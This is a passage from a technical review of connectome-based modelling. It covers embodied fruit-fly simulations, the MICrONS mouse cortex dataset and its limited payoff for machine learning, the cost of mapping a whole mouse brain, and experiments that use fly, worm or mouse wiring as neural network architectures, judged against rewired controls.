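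Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus, who worked on the visual model, told The Transmitter that any random network might make the virtual body walk if someone connected it in the same way. This seems right for walking, because the body's software already has the stepping movements built in. Feeding provides better evidence that the wiring matters, since shuffling the weights in Shiu's model almost always stopped sugar from activating MN9. But Shiu and colleagues had shown that in 2024 without a body, so the video added little evidence about the fly's brain.

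Brunton and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed that realistic movement is weak evidence that a simulated brain works like the real one. They connected a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly's body, randomly pairing the body's 148 sensors with the worm's sensory neurons. They kept the worm's connections fixed and trained only a separate artificial network, which translated the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The virtual body walked very much like a fly, although worms have no legs. They argue that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well in place of the worm's, because the translating network did all the learning.

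### The nerve cord and the Janelia model

A better embodied model would include the nerve cord, which directs much of the fly's movement, and connect the cord's motor neurons to the muscles they control in a real fly. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals* describes a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord in which local loops control parts of the body and weaker long-range connections link the loops.

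Simulations of the cord predict that a circuit of three neurons can generate the rhythm of walking. In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2026) simulated activating the neurons that carry commands down from the brain, one by one. DNg100, which biologists already knew could make a fly walk, drove rhythmic leg activity most strongly. The researchers then removed neurons from the model until they had a minimal circuit that still produced the rhythm, with two excitatory neurons and one inhibitory neuron.

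In November 2026, researchers from Janelia presented a model that connects this kind of wiring to a complete body. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) reports that the researchers linked each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that make it contract, and did the same for thousands of bristles and other sensors that send signals back. They then used machine learning, as in the visual model, to work out how the connected system behaves.

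When the researchers prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, a group of neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord showed activity similar to that in live flies making the same movements. This activity could have been a side effect of turning, so the researchers activated the neurons while the virtual fly was walking straight ahead. It turned, which shows that these neurons help to cause turns in the model. Eon's engineers had programmed their fly to turn when its steering neurons fired, whereas in the Janelia model the signal has to travel through the wiring of the nerve cord to the muscles.

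The result still depends on training, so the warning from the digital sphinx applies here too. A strong check would be to train the same body with scrambled wiring. If the scrambled version walked equally well but its steering neurons no longer caused turns, we could attribute the steering to the fly's real connections. A correct prediction about neurons that nobody has yet tested in live flies would be even stronger evidence, because biologists already knew that the steering neurons help a fly turn.

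## The mouse cortex map and the plan to improve machine learning with it

A US government programme called Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS) funded a map of about one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, partly to improve machine learning. The map is the clearest example of a connectome funded partly for that purpose. Neuroscientists have learned a good deal from the map, but very little of the programme's work seems to have reached everyday machine learning.

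### What the programme promised

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started MICrONS because human analysts still recognised patterns better than software. In its call for proposals, *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS) Program* (2015), the agency said it wanted a "quantum leap in machine learning". The best algorithms of the time were brittle and generalised poorly, whereas a brain can recognise a whole class from a single example. Artificial networks already resembled the cortex in some ways, so IARPA presumed that the gap came from the details of how the two worked. Experiments on a piece of cortex might reveal those details, which engineers could then build into software.

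The plan was to run for five years in three phases. In each phase, teams would study the cortex and write algorithms that did similar jobs, which IARPA would then test. In the first test, the algorithms had to judge how similar things were; in the second, to generalise and classify; and in the third, to recognise something despite changes in its appearance. The first algorithms could draw on published neuroscience, but later ones were supposed to use the teams' own findings. By the end, IARPA hoped for human-like proficiency at tasks such as one-shot learning (learning a category from one example). It also planned to evaluate the algorithms' "neural fidelity", according to IARPA's *MICrONS QA 6*.

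Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"* reported that IARPA had set aside $100 million and recruited three teams.

### Recordings and wiring from the same mouse

In 1979 Francis Crick gave the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons as an example of what neuroscientists could not hope to have. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) recall this remark in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* and present a dataset that comes fairly close to what he described.

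Researchers at Baylor College of Medicine held a mouse's head still above a treadmill and showed it films and moving patterns while a microscope recorded the activity of its neurons. They recorded from the primary visual cortex and three neighbouring visual areas in 14 sessions over about a week. The mouse then went to the Allen Institute, where a machine cut the brain tissue into 27,972 slices. People watched the machine around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop it if several slices in a row were at risk. Five electron microscopes took about six months to photograph the slices, producing 2 petabytes (2 million gigabytes) of images. Software at Princeton University then traced the cells and marked the synapses.

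| What the dataset contains | Number |
|---|---|
| Cells of all kinds | more than 200,000 |
| Synapses that the software detected | 524 million |
| Excitatory neurons with recorded activity | about 75,900 |
| Neurons traced as separate cells, in the larger of the map's two parts | 84,035 |
| Neurons that experts matched by hand to their recordings | 15,439 |
| Neurons with a proofread axon | 1,433 |

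The proofread axons belong to only about 1.7% of the separately traced neurons, and even some of those axons are incomplete. The software traced dendrites very well. When the researchers checked, 99% of the input synapses it had assigned to a neuron did belong to that neuron. Axons are thinner and much harder to trace. Proofreading one takes 100 to 1,000 corrections, and a full-time proofreader can make 400 to 600 axon-extending corrections a week. By September 2024, people and automatic tools had made more than a million corrections to the map.

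Without proofreading, the map would be badly wrong about strong connections. The software found more than 10,000 pairs of excitatory neurons that seemed to be connected by four or more synapses. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* reports that about 97% of these pairs were errors in which the software merged parts of different cells. In the fly, by contrast, several synapses between two neurons are usually a good sign that the connection is real.

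Even when a neuron is well traced, only some of its output synapses can be followed to cells with known activity. Bae and colleagues describe a neuron with 1,412 output synapses. They could follow 1,053 of these to a single cell body each, and 365 to neurons that the Baylor team had recorded. The recordings also cover only excitatory neurons, so nobody knows what the inhibitory cells in the map were doing. Still, modellers have wanted this kind of dataset, which pairs wiring with activity, and the simulated mouse cortex on Fugaku had no such wiring.

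### A model that learned from activity

The recordings lasted only minutes per neuron, and the mouse is dead, so researchers can't show it anything new. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) presents an artificial network that predicts how the mouse's neurons would have responded to other videos.

The network has four parts. One uses the eye's position to work out what the mouse could see, and another accounts for running and pupil size, which reflect how alert the mouse is. A large shared part, the core, turns the video into 512 visual features. The last part gives each neuron a location in the visual field and 512 weights, which set how strongly each feature at that location drives the neuron.

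Wang and colleagues trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight other mice. They then froze the core and fitted the remaining parts to four new mice. For comparison, they trained a complete network from scratch on each new mouse. They scored both networks by the correlation between predicted and real responses to unseen videos, adjusted so that 1 is the best possible score given the noise in the recordings.

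| Test on new mice | Recording needed with the shared core | Recording needed from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.65 on natural videos | less than 30 minutes | more than 60 minutes |
| Score above 0.55 on drifting striped patches | 16 minutes | more than an hour |

The second result is more impressive because neither network had seen striped patches in training. For the MICrONS mouse, which had less recording time per session than the others, the shared core raised the scores from 0.48–0.65 to 0.58–0.76.

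The researchers then tested whether they could predict a neuron's anatomical properties from its 512 weights. Using the weights alone, a simple statistical classifier identified which of four visual areas a neuron was in with 68% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. It identified which of 11 cell types a neuron was with 32% accuracy, compared with 9% for guessing, so it was still wrong about two times in three. Cell types also lie at different depths, and deeper recordings are noisier, so the classifier might have been detecting depth rather than cell type. But the weights still improved the predictions when the classifier was also given each neuron's depth.

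Wang and colleagues gave their model neural activity and predicted anatomical features, the reverse of Lappalainen and colleagues' approach of predicting activity from the fly connectome. Their network did not use the electron microscope images. Its core consists of standard machine learning components rather than the mouse's circuits, so it is a simulation of the visual cortex, not an emulation. The researchers attribute most of its improvement over earlier models to having much more data, as is common in AI. Here machine learning improved neuroscience, although IARPA had hoped to improve machine learning through neuroscience.

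### Similar neurons connect more often

Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used the same network to study the wiring. They started with 148 neurons whose axons had been proofread and found 4,811 recorded neurons that received synapses from them. To measure how similarly two neurons respond, they fed 250 ten-second videos to the network and correlated the predicted responses. The mouse had seen only six clips repeatedly, too few to measure this precisely, but the main results were the same with its recorded responses.

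Neurons may connect simply because they are close together, so Ding and colleagues compared three groups for each axon:

- neurons that received a synapse from it
- neurons with a dendrite within 5 thousandths of a millimetre of the axon but no synapse
- neurons in the same region whose dendrites never came that close.

The first group responded most like the axon's own neuron, the second less so, and the third least. This "like-to-like" rule held within the primary visual cortex, within the neighbouring areas and in both directions between them. The near misses make the result convincing, because they show that the axon had many other neurons close enough to connect to. In the primary visual cortex, it made only about one synapse for every millimetre of dendrite within reach.

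The network also let the team separate what a neuron responds to from where in the visual field it responds. A neuron's axon tended to run alongside the dendrites of neurons similar to it in either respect. Among the neurons it ran alongside, only a shared preference for the same visual features made a synapse more likely.

The rule is only a tendency, so a modeller couldn't use it to work out which neurons connect. Similar pairs also had larger synapses, but the correlation was only 0.032, so similarity accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in size. All the wiring data come from one mouse. Some axons were not fully traced, so some connected pairs will have been counted as near misses, which probably makes the rule look weaker than it is.

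In the part of the study most relevant to machine learning, Ding and colleagues trained an ordinary recurrent neural network, whose units feed back to one another, to classify images. Training strengthened the same like-to-like pattern to about the level seen in the mouse. Removing like-to-like connections then reduced the network's accuracy more than removing randomly chosen connections of the same strength.

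This suggests that the pattern is useful, but that engineers may not need to copy it, since ordinary training already produces it. The experiment compared a network before and after training, so it can't show whether a network that started with the pattern would learn faster or from fewer examples, which is the advantage IARPA was looking for.

### What reached machine learning practice

IARPA reported much more modest results than it had aimed for. Its fact sheet, *MICrONS* (2022), says that in mid-2019 the programme gave the first proof of concept that a "neurally informed algorithm" could outperform the state of the art. By the end of the programme, the teams had delivered pattern recognition algorithms that coped better with noise in difficult visual scenes. The fact sheet doesn't name the algorithms or say how much better they performed, and it reports no success at one-shot learning.

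The proof of concept may be the work of Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, several of whom also worked on the MICrONS dataset. They wanted to make image classifiers less vulnerable to adversarial noise, meaning small changes to a picture that make a network misidentify it. Their method had four steps:

1. Show photographs to mice and record thousands of neurons in the visual cortex.
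2. Train a model to predict the responses, which removes much of the noise in the recordings.
3. Use the model to calculate how similar the brain's responses are for millions of pairs of images.
4. Train an image classifier with a penalty whenever its internal responses to a pair are more or less similar than the mouse's.

The classifiers became more robust to adversarial noise. This is a real transfer from mouse brains to machine learning, but it used no connectome, and the method may not need mouse data either. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.83 between the mouse-based similarity of two images and a simple comparison of their pixels. It proposes using the pixel comparison instead, which anyone can calculate from the images without brain surgery.

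No algorithm or benchmark in common use seems to have come from MICrONS, though intelligence agencies may use some of the delivered algorithms without publicising it. The findings that Bae and colleagues list from the 2025 studies are about cell types, wiring and visual responses, not new ways for machines to learn. The programme's most useful software was probably its tools for tracing neurons and correcting the tracings, which also helped researchers complete the fly connectome.

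Part of the explanation is that the work took longer than planned. IARPA planned for experiments to guide the algorithms within five years, but nearly ten years after the call for proposals the teams had proofread only 1,433 axons. MICrONS is therefore weak evidence that cortical wiring has nothing to offer machine learning, and better evidence that mapping a mammalian connectome is a slow and expensive way to look for new algorithms.

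### Why nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain

A mouse brain has roughly 440 times the volume of the MICrONS sample. At the same rate, the five microscopes would need about 220 years to photograph it, and the images would fill nearly an exabyte (a billion gigabytes). More and faster microscopes can solve the problem of imaging time. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) describes electron microscopy as the most reliable way to image a whole mouse brain in the near term.

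Proofreading is the larger burden. At the MICrONS rate, making 100 corrections to an axon takes about one working day. Even if every neuron took only a day, proofreading 70 million neurons would take 280,000 person-years. Many of the brain's neurons are small and might need less work, but others have axons that run much further than the MICrONS sample could show.

E11 Bio (2024), an organisation developing a rival method, adapted these estimates from a report for the Wellcome Trust:

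| Stage | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | 5 years | $300 million |
| Aligning the images and tracing the cells | 2 years | $800 million |
| Proofreading | 7 to 15 years | $7 billion to $21 billion |

If the stages ran one after another, the project would take 14 to 22 years. E11 Bio (2025) later estimated, from the effort spent on MICrONS, that the cost would be tens of billions of dollars. E11 Bio has an interest in making the conventional method look expensive, but the person-years above also suggest a very high cost.

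Better software could make proofreading cheaper. In *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER*, Januszewski, Templier and colleagues describe an AI system that proposes several ways to join the fragments of a neuron and judges which resulting shape is plausible. On a sample of mouse cortex, it made about a tenth as many errors in tracing axons as the best earlier method. They calculate that proofreading a whole mouse brain could be up to 84 times faster than previous estimates assumed. If the cost fell 84-fold too, E11 Bio's figures for proofreading would drop to between $83 million and $250 million, less than the cost of imaging. That is the best case, and nobody has yet shown the speed-up across a whole brain, where axons are longer and regions differ.

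E11 Bio's method, PRISM, makes each neuron produce a different combination of proteins, which acts as a barcode. Software can join two neuron fragments that carry the same barcode, even where the images don't show the link between them. Barcodes suit expansion microscopy, in which researchers swell the tissue until a light microscope can resolve its finest fibres. This approach could also show molecules that electron microscopes miss, but it is less developed than electron microscopy.

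Jain and Lichtman wrote in 2026 that many labs were still working out how to map the full mouse connectome, so any completion date is a guess. A finished map would lack most of the recordings of neural activity that made MICrONS valuable. Zanichelli and colleagues write that microscopes can now record the activity of about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, less than 2% of the neurons in its brain. They expect coverage to stay limited for the foreseeable future.

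## Connectomes used as neural network architectures

The MICrONS teams looked for principles in cortical wiring that engineers could turn into algorithms. Other researchers have used an animal's wiring directly as the design of an artificial network. They hope that evolution has arranged the connections so that some tasks are easier to learn, which machine learning researchers call an inductive bias. Several teams report such an advantage, but its size depends heavily on what they compare the connectome with. In two recent tests against rewired versions of a fly's connectome, the advantage was close to zero in one and up to 25 percentage points in the other.

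### Masks, reservoirs and graph controllers

The most flexible method treats the connectome as a mask. In an ordinary recurrent network, any unit may connect to any other, and training sets the strength of every connection. A mask is a grid of ones and zeros, with a one wherever the animal has a connection, and the program multiplies each strength by the matching entry. If neuron A connects to B in the fly but not to C, training can set the strength from A to B to 0.3 or −2, but the strength from A to C stays at zero. A plain mask ignores synapse counts, so it treats a connection with one synapse the same as one with 1,000. Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model is similar but stricter, because it also kept the relative synapse counts.

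A reservoir also keeps its connection strengths fixed. The input sets off activity that spreads through the network, and training adjusts only an output layer, which learns what mixtures of that activity go with each answer. McAllister, Wade and colleagues (2025) explain that this avoids the heavy computation of ordinary training. But reservoirs with random connections are unreliable, because one can perform far better than another. Using a connectome's wiring instead might give consistently good performance.

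A graph controller gives each neuron a list of numbers instead of a single activity level. At each step, a neuron adds up the lists of the neurons that connect to it, weighted by the connectome, and a small trained network shared by all the neurons turns the total into the neuron's new list. Other trained networks feed sensor readings to the sensory neurons and convert the output neurons' lists into movements.

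| Method | What the connectome fixes | What training sets |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | which connections exist | the strength of each connection |
| Reservoir | which connections exist and how strong they are | the output layer, and sometimes the input layer |
| Graph controller | which connections exist and, usually, how strong they are | the rule for updating neurons, plus the input and output networks |

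### When the trained parts do the work

All three designs include trained parts that might perform the task with almost any wiring in the middle. The worm connectome used to make a virtual fly walk was an extreme example. More examples appeared in September 2026, when programmers connected the MaleCNS map to video games within days of its release.

In one video, a virtual fly plays Beat Saber, a game in which the player slices blocks in time to music. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations whose source code he could find. The fly's creator had said that it was overtrained on one track and didn't work on others, and it made little use of what it saw. It could probably play without seeing at all, because the blocks in a given track always arrive at the same moments. A trained output layer can learn when to swing from any network whose activity differs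 from one moment of the song to the next, and many random networks have activity that varied.

Mineault found that other projects trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connectome's own connections through training. He thinks that the connectome is "beside the point" in these cases, and that getting an intact connectome to turn sensation into action is still a research problem.

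A demonstration with the shooting game Doom relied more on the fly's own wiring. Its creator, Alex Wormuth, converts each frame into signals for 3,335 neurons that detect brightness and 811 that receive colour, then translates the network's activity into turns, steps and shots, according to Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026). When the character takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons, which changes the strength of nearly 4,200 connections in the fly's memory centre, according to PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*. The learning is therefore supposed to happen inside the connectome. After thousands of rounds, the character still could not survive. Wormuth warned that there was no evidence yet of the model learning to live longer, and that an earlier version had failed tests of simple conditioning. A similar project with Super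 Mario 64 did no better. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* describes a clip in which Mario repeatedly takes off and bumps into a wall.

### How to rewire a network fairly

To show that a connectome's wiring is responsible for a good score, researchers have to change the wiring and keep everything else the same. The easiest control is a random network with the same number of neurons and connections, but it also changes how the connections are distributed among neurons. Real connectomes have hubs, such as the fly neuron CT1, which has thousands of partners, whereas nearly every neuron in a random network has a similar number of connections. A connectome might therefore beat a random network simply because it has hubs.

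Degree-preserving rewiring rules out that explanation. The program picks two connections, say A → B and C → D, and exchanges their targets, which gives A → D and C → B. It rejects the swap if either new connection already exists. Here is one swap in a network with four connections:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| A → B | A → D |
| C → D | C → B |
| B → A | B → A |
| D → C | D → C |

Before the swap, A and B sent signals to each other, C and D did the same, and no signals passed between the two pairs. Every neuron still has one input and one output after the swap, but signals now travel in a ring from A to D, C, B and back to A. Both mutual connections are gone, and a signal from A takes four steps to return instead of two.

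A real control needs a great many swaps. Even if the rewired network learns less well than the original, the comparison doesn't show which property of the animal's connections helped.

### A lead that came from the starting values

Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, showed that a weak control can easily produce a false advantage. He trained the fly visual network of Lappalainen and colleagues to identify which of six directions an edge was moving in, and scored it by its loss, a measure of error.

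The first comparison between the fly's wiring and a random network started both with values from earlier training on the fly's wiring. Those values suited the connectome, but there was no reason for them to suit a random network. After five training steps, the loss was 0.514 with the fly's wiring and 0.698 with the random network. The network with the fly's wiring also had less active neurons and ran faster.

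| Starting values | Control network | Control's loss minus the connectome's, after 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| From a network already trained with the fly's wiring | random | 0.184 |
| The same untrained values for both | random | −0.002 |
| The same untrained values for both | five rewired networks | 0.002 |

Starting both networks from the same untrained values removed the difference in loss, even against the random network. The fly's wiring still had slightly lower activity, but this difference disappeared when Dhiman used degree-preserving rewiring. The connectome version still ran somewhat faster, which may depend on how the computer stores the connections.

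The rewired networks kept at least two thirds of the fly's connections. Each one had 250,000 swaps, and a swap changes two connections, so at most 500,000 of about 1.5 million were different. The true share changed is probably nearer 28%, because some swaps would have hit connections that had already changed. These controls might therefore have done well because of the wiring they kept. That can't explain the whole result, though, since the random network kept almost none of the fly's wiring and also matched the fly network's loss.

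A more serious limit is that training lasted only five or ten steps. The network had to give the direction as two coordinates, and always answering zero for both would give a loss of 0.5 if the program averages the two errors, as software often does, or 1 if it adds them, as the paper's formula does. If it averages them, none of the networks had learned anything useful about direction. So Dhiman's experiment is good evidence that the original lead was an artefact, but weak evidence about what the fly's wiring could do with full training.

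### Fly wiring that learned to add

In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, Cho, Kang and Kim (2026) trained for much longer and rewired their controls much more thoroughly. They used MaleCNS as a mask and trained one strength for each of its 25.6 million connections. The model omits synapse signs, synaptic delays and differences between neuron types. For each control, they made five swaps per connection, which left 0.6% of the original connections in place.

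The first task was to add two whole numbers whose sum is at most 100. There are 5,151 such sums, and the network trained on 3,584 of them. The researchers kept both orders of a sum in the same set, so if 38 + 45 was used for training, 45 + 38 was not used for testing. They fed the digits to randomly chosen neurons, let the activity circulate for 64 steps, and read the answer from 101 other groups of neurons, one for each possible answer.

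For the second task, they stimulated the neurons that carry touch, taste, movement and pressure signals from the fly's legs, and trained the network to describe the events with a vocabulary of 100 words. In one scene, for example, strong pressure on the right middle leg comes before weak movement on the right front leg. Each test used a scene, the same events in reverse order, and a description of each. To pass, the network had to rate both correct pairings of scene and description above both wrong ones, which would happen by chance one time in six.

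| Test | Fly wiring | Rewired | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 92.77% | 67.93% | 0.51% (always the same answer) |
| Language, with four different placements of the inputs and outputs | 61.59% | 44.17% | 16.67% (guessing) |
| Language, with one placement and 20 rewired networks | 71.35% | 46.56% | 16.67% (guessing) |

The gaps are large, and the runs don't overlap. On the addition task, the worst of the four runs with fly wiring scored 78.8%, and the best of the eight rewired runs 72.5%. On the language task, none of the 20 rewired networks scored above 58.9%. The addition inputs went to random neurons, so the advantage there can't come from a match between the task and what those neurons do in the fly.

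There were few runs, however. The eight rewired addition runs used only three rewired networks, and most of the language scores come from a single run. Cho and colleagues also chose the training settings while working with one placement of the language inputs and outputs. The advantage was 26 points at that placement, compared with 12 to 16 at the other three. The settings may have happened to suit the fly's wiring, and the rewired networks might have caught up with settings of their own.

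The tasks are also tiny for a network of this size. The network had about 7,100 trainable strengths for every sum it trained on, and an ordinary computer can add two numbers with one instruction. On the language task, it almost never distinguished scenes that differed only in whether a signal started quickly or slowly. The researchers also tried a conventional fully connected network with about the same number of trainable strengths but only 5,058 units. It scored 8.7% on the language test, worse than guessing, so beating it means little. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a fly's wiring would serve an engineer better than a good standard network.

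### What the rewired networks had lost

The four-neuron example shows what might have handicapped the rewired controls. In the fly, 29.9% of connections have a partner running the other way, compared with 0.5% in the controls. Rewiring also shortened the average shortest route from a leg's sensory neurons to an output neuron, from 2.55 steps in the fly to 1.38 in the controls.

There is separate evidence that two-way connections matter. Talpir and Schneidman (2026), in *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, trained all 4,096 possible four-neuron networks on each of the 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four inputs. Networks with loops of two or three neurons could compute many more of the functions than networks without them, and the simplest network that could compute a given function often contained such loops. In larger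 networks, adding short loops again helped more than adding connections without loops.

So the fly's wiring may have won largely because it has many two-way connections, a property that an engineer could build into any network without a connectome. Cho and colleagues suggest controls that keep two-way connections, communities of closely linked neurons or the length of sensory routes. Several experiments could separate the possible explanations:

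- Swap two-way connections only with each other, so that A ⇄ B and C ⇄ D become A ⇄ D and C ⇄ B.
- Swap connections only within and between the same communities, so that the large-scale layout survives.
- Build a random network in which 30% of connections run both ways and take nothing else from the fly.
- Choose the best training settings for each network separately, and train until none of them improves.
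- Repeat the test with the wiring of a second fly.

If a random network with 30% two-way connections scored as well as the fly connectome, engineers would need only that one number from the connectome. The case for copying the map itself would be much stronger if all the controls scored worse and a second fly's connectome did as well as the first.

### A fly brain that steers a virtual body

The fly's wiring might be more useful for a task closer to what flies do. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used FlyWire's brain map as a graph controller for a virtual fly's body. The model, FlyGM, gives each neuron a list of 32 numbers and a trained descriptor, which stands in for properties the map doesn't record, such as excitability. FlyGM first learned to imitate a conventional walking controller, then improved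 by trial and error.

The researchers trained several alternatives the same way and measured how far, in degrees, the body's angle was from its target. In the harder test below, the fly makes slightly more than one full turn per second.

| Controller | Error when walking straight at 2 cm/s | Error in a fast turn at 3 cm/s |
|---|---|---|
| Fly wiring with synapse counts and signs | 4.96 | 8.29 |
| Fly wiring with all connections equal | 4.91 | 11.00 |
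| Rewired, all connections equal | 7.84 | 13.55 |
| Random network, all connections equal | 12.11 | 125.36 |
| Conventional layered network | 6.76 | 13.90 |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the drop in error from 13.55 to 8.29 in the fast turn, but that comparison changes the wiring and also replaces equal connections with the fly's synapse counts and signs. The fair comparison changes only the wiring, and the error falls from 13.55 to 11.00, a cut of about 19% instead of 39%. The fly's wiring still does better than the rewired network, and its advantage is larger when walking straight. It even did better in every test when the researchers removed its trained descriptors and left them in the rewired network, although the difference in the fast turn was too small to mean much.

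The random network is a poor control because its error is so large. Someone who compared FlyGM with that network alone would wrongly conclude that the fly's wiring was essential for turning. The rewired and conventional networks could also turn, with moderately larger errors than FlyGM's.

It is also unclear why the wiring helped. FlyGM compresses all the body's sensor readings into one short summary and sends it to every sensory neuron, so a neuron that detects smells in a real fly receives the same information as one that detects touch. A trained network then reads all the output neurons together, because the map has no nerve cord to connect them to the legs. Which connections are excitatory and which inhibitory is also doubtful. Jin and colleagues treated glutamate as excitatory, whereas Shiu and colleagues had treated it as inhibitory. If Jin and colleagues were wrong, training evidently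 worked despite the error. Their rewiring preserved only the number of inputs and outputs, so it probably destroyed most of the two-way connections. FlyGM also needs more memory and more computing per step than the conventional network, which would make it less practical as a controller.

### Fixed wiring from flies and worms

In a reservoir, the trained layers around the connectome can still account for most of the accuracy, even though fixing the connectome's connections should make for a cleaner test. *Biological Processing Units* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) placed the connectome of a fly larva's brain, with about 3,000 neurons and 65,000 connections, between a trained input layer and a trained output layer. This network scored 98% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, while a control with the same trained layers around a fixed random layer scored 97%. On CIFAR-10, a harder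 set of small colour photographs, the connectome network scored 58% and the control 52%.

The control scored 97% on the digits, so that task needs hardly anything from the connectome. For the photographs, the input layer alone would have about 1.3 million trained weights, 20 times the number of connections in the connectome. The six-point gap on the photographs could still be real, but it might arise because signals circulate in the larval brain and pass through the control only once. Yu and colleagues could have settled this by testing a rewired larval brain, but they did not. Two of their other results suggest that the neurons' natural roles mattered little. When trained on few images, a group of 26 neurons involved in breathing classified images better than a group of 29 involved in sight. The score on the photographs also kept rising as the researchers enlarged the network up to fivefold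 by adding random neurons with similar statistics.

Their chess results are harder to interpret. A version of the network solved 91.7% of a set of puzzles, more than a conventional network with 9 million parameters did. But it also used a trained network in front of the connectome to process the board position, and a standard program that searched six moves ahead, so we can't tell from the score how much the larval brain contributed.

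Networks that borrow a circuit's layout without copying every connection raise the same difficulty. *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (2026) describes FlyVision, which keeps the fly's separate pathways for brightening and darkening. It scored 78.0% on the same colour photographs with about 81,000 trained parameters, while ResNet18, a standard image classifier, scored 83.4% with 11.2 million. FlyVision's score is impressive for so small a network, but the two networks differ in many ways, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the fly's layout was responsible.

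The worm's wiring has performed no better than random wiring. In *The structure dilemma in biological and artificial neural networks*, Pircher, Pircher and colleagues (2021) turned it into a recurrent network and trained the connection strengths, so the wiring served as a mask and not strictly as a reservoir. The network classified about 93% of the handwritten digits correctly. A random network did about as well, both on the digits and on a set of clothing pictures. This result is informative because random networks are usually the easiest controls to beat.

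Fixed wiring may have other advantages. *Non-random brain connectome wiring enables robust and efficient neural network function* compares reservoirs based on parts of the fly connectome with random ones that have equally few connections. According to Cho and colleagues' summary, the two kinds generally performed about equally well, but the fly's wiring did more with the same total connection strength and was more robust to losing neurons and to changes in settings. This robustness would be useful because random reservoirs vary so much. The random reservoirs matched the fly's only in number of connections, though, so hubs might explain the benefit. Cho and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Morra and colleagues that tested connectome reservoirs under many settings on predicting time series and producing several kinds of behaviour.

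Mammalian versions have had to use much coarser maps, which show connections between brain regions rather than between individual neurons. *Functional Whole-Brain Models* (Senden, Dalla Porta and colleagues, 2026) describes how reservoirs built from macaque, marmoset and human maps could perform memory tasks. In a related set of trained networks, the biological layout affected how they learned, but the networks became capable only once their connection strengths had diversified.

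### Starting values from the mouse cortex

The MICrONS data allow a test in mammals at the level of single neurons. Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, built recurrent networks of 312 units, each matched to a mouse neuron. They set the starting strength of the connection between two units according to how similar the matching neurons' recorded activity was. During training, they penalised long connections, measuring length from the neurons' real positions, and added a penalty that depended on how easily signals could pass between two units along all available routes.

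They compared 11 versions on three simple tasks: choosing a direction after a delay, judging the main direction in a noisy picture, and deciding whether to respond or hold back. The four versions below all had both penalties.

| Starting strengths | Positions | Delayed choice | Noisy direction | Respond or hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From mouse activity | real | 91.7% | 86.5% | 94.8% |
| The same values, shuffled among the connections | real | 95.0% | 86.6% | 95.1% |
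| Random | real | 62.8% | 81.2% | 93.9% |
| Random | regular grid | 62.4% | about 50% | about 50% |

The values from mouse activity gave the largest benefit overall, but they worked just as well after shuffling, so it didn't matter which pair of neurons each value came from. The mixture of strong and weak values probably helped, and an engineer could reproduce that without mouse data. However, the networks did worse when Shakiba and colleagues drew fresh values from the same distribution and put them in the original places, which doesn't fit this explanation.

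Using real positions instead of a regular grid helped a great deal in networks that started with random connection strengths, at least on two of the tasks. But a regular grid is an unusual arrangement, and the researchers did not try scattering the units at random. The baselines were also weak. A plain recurrent network scored about 50% on two of the tasks after ten passes through the training data. Such networks can normally learn tasks this simple, so it may have needed longer training or different settings.

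The measured wiring contributed least. It influenced the networks only through the penalty based on signal routes, and changing that penalty had smaller effects that varied by task.

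## What machine learning has taken from neuroscience

Machine learning has borrowed a good deal from neuroscience, including principles such as learning by adjusting the connections between simple units. It has also borrowed circuit patterns, meaning the rough layout of a group of neurons without its exact connections. One of these patterns became the convolutional network, for years the standard design for image recognition. Few engineers use anything that came from a connectome, and measured wiring has mostly stayed in laboratory experiments, such as those with trained connectome masks.

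### From cat neurons to convolutional networks

In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began showing bars and edges to anaesthetised cats while recording single neurons in their visual cortex. Some neurons, which they called simple cells, fired for an edge at a particular angle in a particular place. Others, called complex cells, also responded most strongly to one angle but kept firing when the edge moved a little. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a complex cell gets its input from several simple cells tuned to the same angle in neighbouring places.

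In 1980 the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built this arrangement into the Neocognitron, a network for recognising patterns such as written characters. Its first layer checked every position in the image for small features. Units in the next layer responded if any detector in a small neighbourhood had found its feature. Further pairs of layers combined small features into larger ones.

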